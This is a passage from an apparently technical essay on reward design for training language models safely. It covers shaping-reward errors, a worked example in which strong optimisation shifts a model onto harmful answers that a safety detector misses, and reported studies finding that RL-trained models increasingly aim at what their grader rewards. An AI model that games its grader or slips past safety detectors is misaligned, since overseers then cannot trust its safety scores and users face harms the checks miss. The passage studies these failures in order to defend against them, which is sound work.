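One is the end of the episode. A potential of 1 everywhere should lower the starting value from 0.9 to −0.1, but they report 0.71. The difference of 0.81 is the discounted potential of the last state, which they didn't set to zero. This was harmless in that problem, but it can change which action is best. Suppose that with a failure penalty of 3, jumping is worth 9 to the ledge robot and staying is worth 10, so it stays. If a language model mistakenly gives the failure state a potential of 2 and all other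 states 0, and the episode ends there, jumping is worth 10.8, so the robot jumps.

The other gap appears when the subgoal changes. The shaping term ends one step with the score for the old subgoal and begins the next with the score for the new one, so the two don't cancel. If "fetch the key" finishes with a score of 1 and "open the door" starts at 0, the agent keeps a bonus for completing the subgoal. That bonus could make a detour through a pointless subgoal worthwhile. Using the new subgoal's score both at the end of the first step and at the start of the next closes the gap.

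Even with both repairs, a correct warning from the language model would not change the best policy, just as using the barrier function as the ledge robot's potential did not change the robot's.

### Satisfying the detector

The main objection to certificate rewards for language models is that they certify only what a learned classifier detects. The theorems about penalties and barriers still hold when the classifier defines the failure set, but they then apply to the texts it flags. Training may therefore produce a model that passes the classifier but lacks the property the reward was meant to preserve.

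The formula for the KL penalty shows how this can happen without the model intending it. In the earlier example, suppose the reference model gives two kinds of answer, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second kind is harmful but has the higher reward. The detector catches 99% of the harmful answers, weighted by how often the reference model gives them. The designer applies a very large penalty to every answer the detector catches.

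| Weight β | Harmful answers, no detector | Harmful answers, with penalty | Harmful answers the detector finds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 96% | 0% |

The penalty works well with β = 1 but hardly reduces harm with β = 0.1, because training then moves almost all the probability to the 1% of harmful answers that the detector misses. Both rows use the same detector, and it flags nothing in either. Its accuracy on the reference model's answers is weak evidence of its accuracy after strong optimisation.

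The barrier filters show milder versions of the same problem. The text that ended in hashtags met a sentiment classifier's condition at every token. *BarrierSteer* stopped nearly all the attacks that resembled its training data but was less reliable against one that adapted to it. With a certificate reward, training itself does the optimising that the attacker did in that case.

There is also evidence that training can make a model aim at its grader. A model that does what the grader rewards may have inferred that users want the same thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates these explanations by fine-tuning models on synthetic documents, so that each model believes its grader rewards one behaviour while its users or developers want another. The researchers then observed which behaviour each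 model chose. Among versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training, later versions more strongly favoured the behaviour they believed the grader rewarded.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) gives a mathematical account of why traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If this is right, adding a safety detector to a broad set of training tasks could strengthen both the behaviour the detector rewards and a general tendency to please graders.

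The o3 result is a reason to be less confident that a model with a high safety reward is safe, particularly when the same detector supplies both the reward and the final test. But the result comes from one training run and concerns a conflict that the researchers created, so it doesn't show that a model trained with a safety detector will cause harm that the detector misses.

A wider margin helps only if the detector's error has a limit. Singh and colleagues show that if a smooth substitute differs from the original classifier by at most η everywhere, anything that passes the substitute by a margin larger than η also passes the original. The same reasoning would apply to the gap between a classifier and real harm, but nobody has such a limit for harmful text. A small average error isn't enough, because training can move the model towards outputs where the error is largest.

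### Properties that a program can check

The objection is much weaker for properties that can be checked without a learned detector. A program can compare files before and after a task, list an agent's permissions or count the rows in a table. If the property is "no file outside the project folder has changed", a correct comparison of the files tests that property directly.

These properties also suit Lamport's method of proof. To show that an agent's permissions never grow beyond an approved list, an engineer checks that they start within the list and that no command can add anything else. As in Lamport's buffer example, the invariant may have to be stronger than the property the engineer cares about. In the scheduling example, "the customer table keeps all its rows" is true until midnight. Adding "and no scheduled job will delete from it" gives a property that the engineer can check step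 by step.

An exact check makes clear which property the reward covers, but it can leave out much of what the designer wanted. For example, an agent that changes only permitted files may still fill them with errors.

The other reply is to enforce the property outside the reward. A softmax can't give a forbidden command zero probability, but an operating system can refuse to run the command however much reward the agent expects from it. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes barrier filters that override or adjust a model's commands before a machine carries them out.

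A reward is still useful alongside enforcement. A small penalty for each refused command serves the same purpose here as it did for the robots trained behind a filter. If a correct permission system does the refusing, a mistake in the penalty may make the agent less useful but can't give it access it lacks.

Enforcement can't replace judgement about content. A permission system can stop an agent from sending emails, but if it allows them, a person or a learned detector still has to judge whether a particular message is misleading or dangerous.
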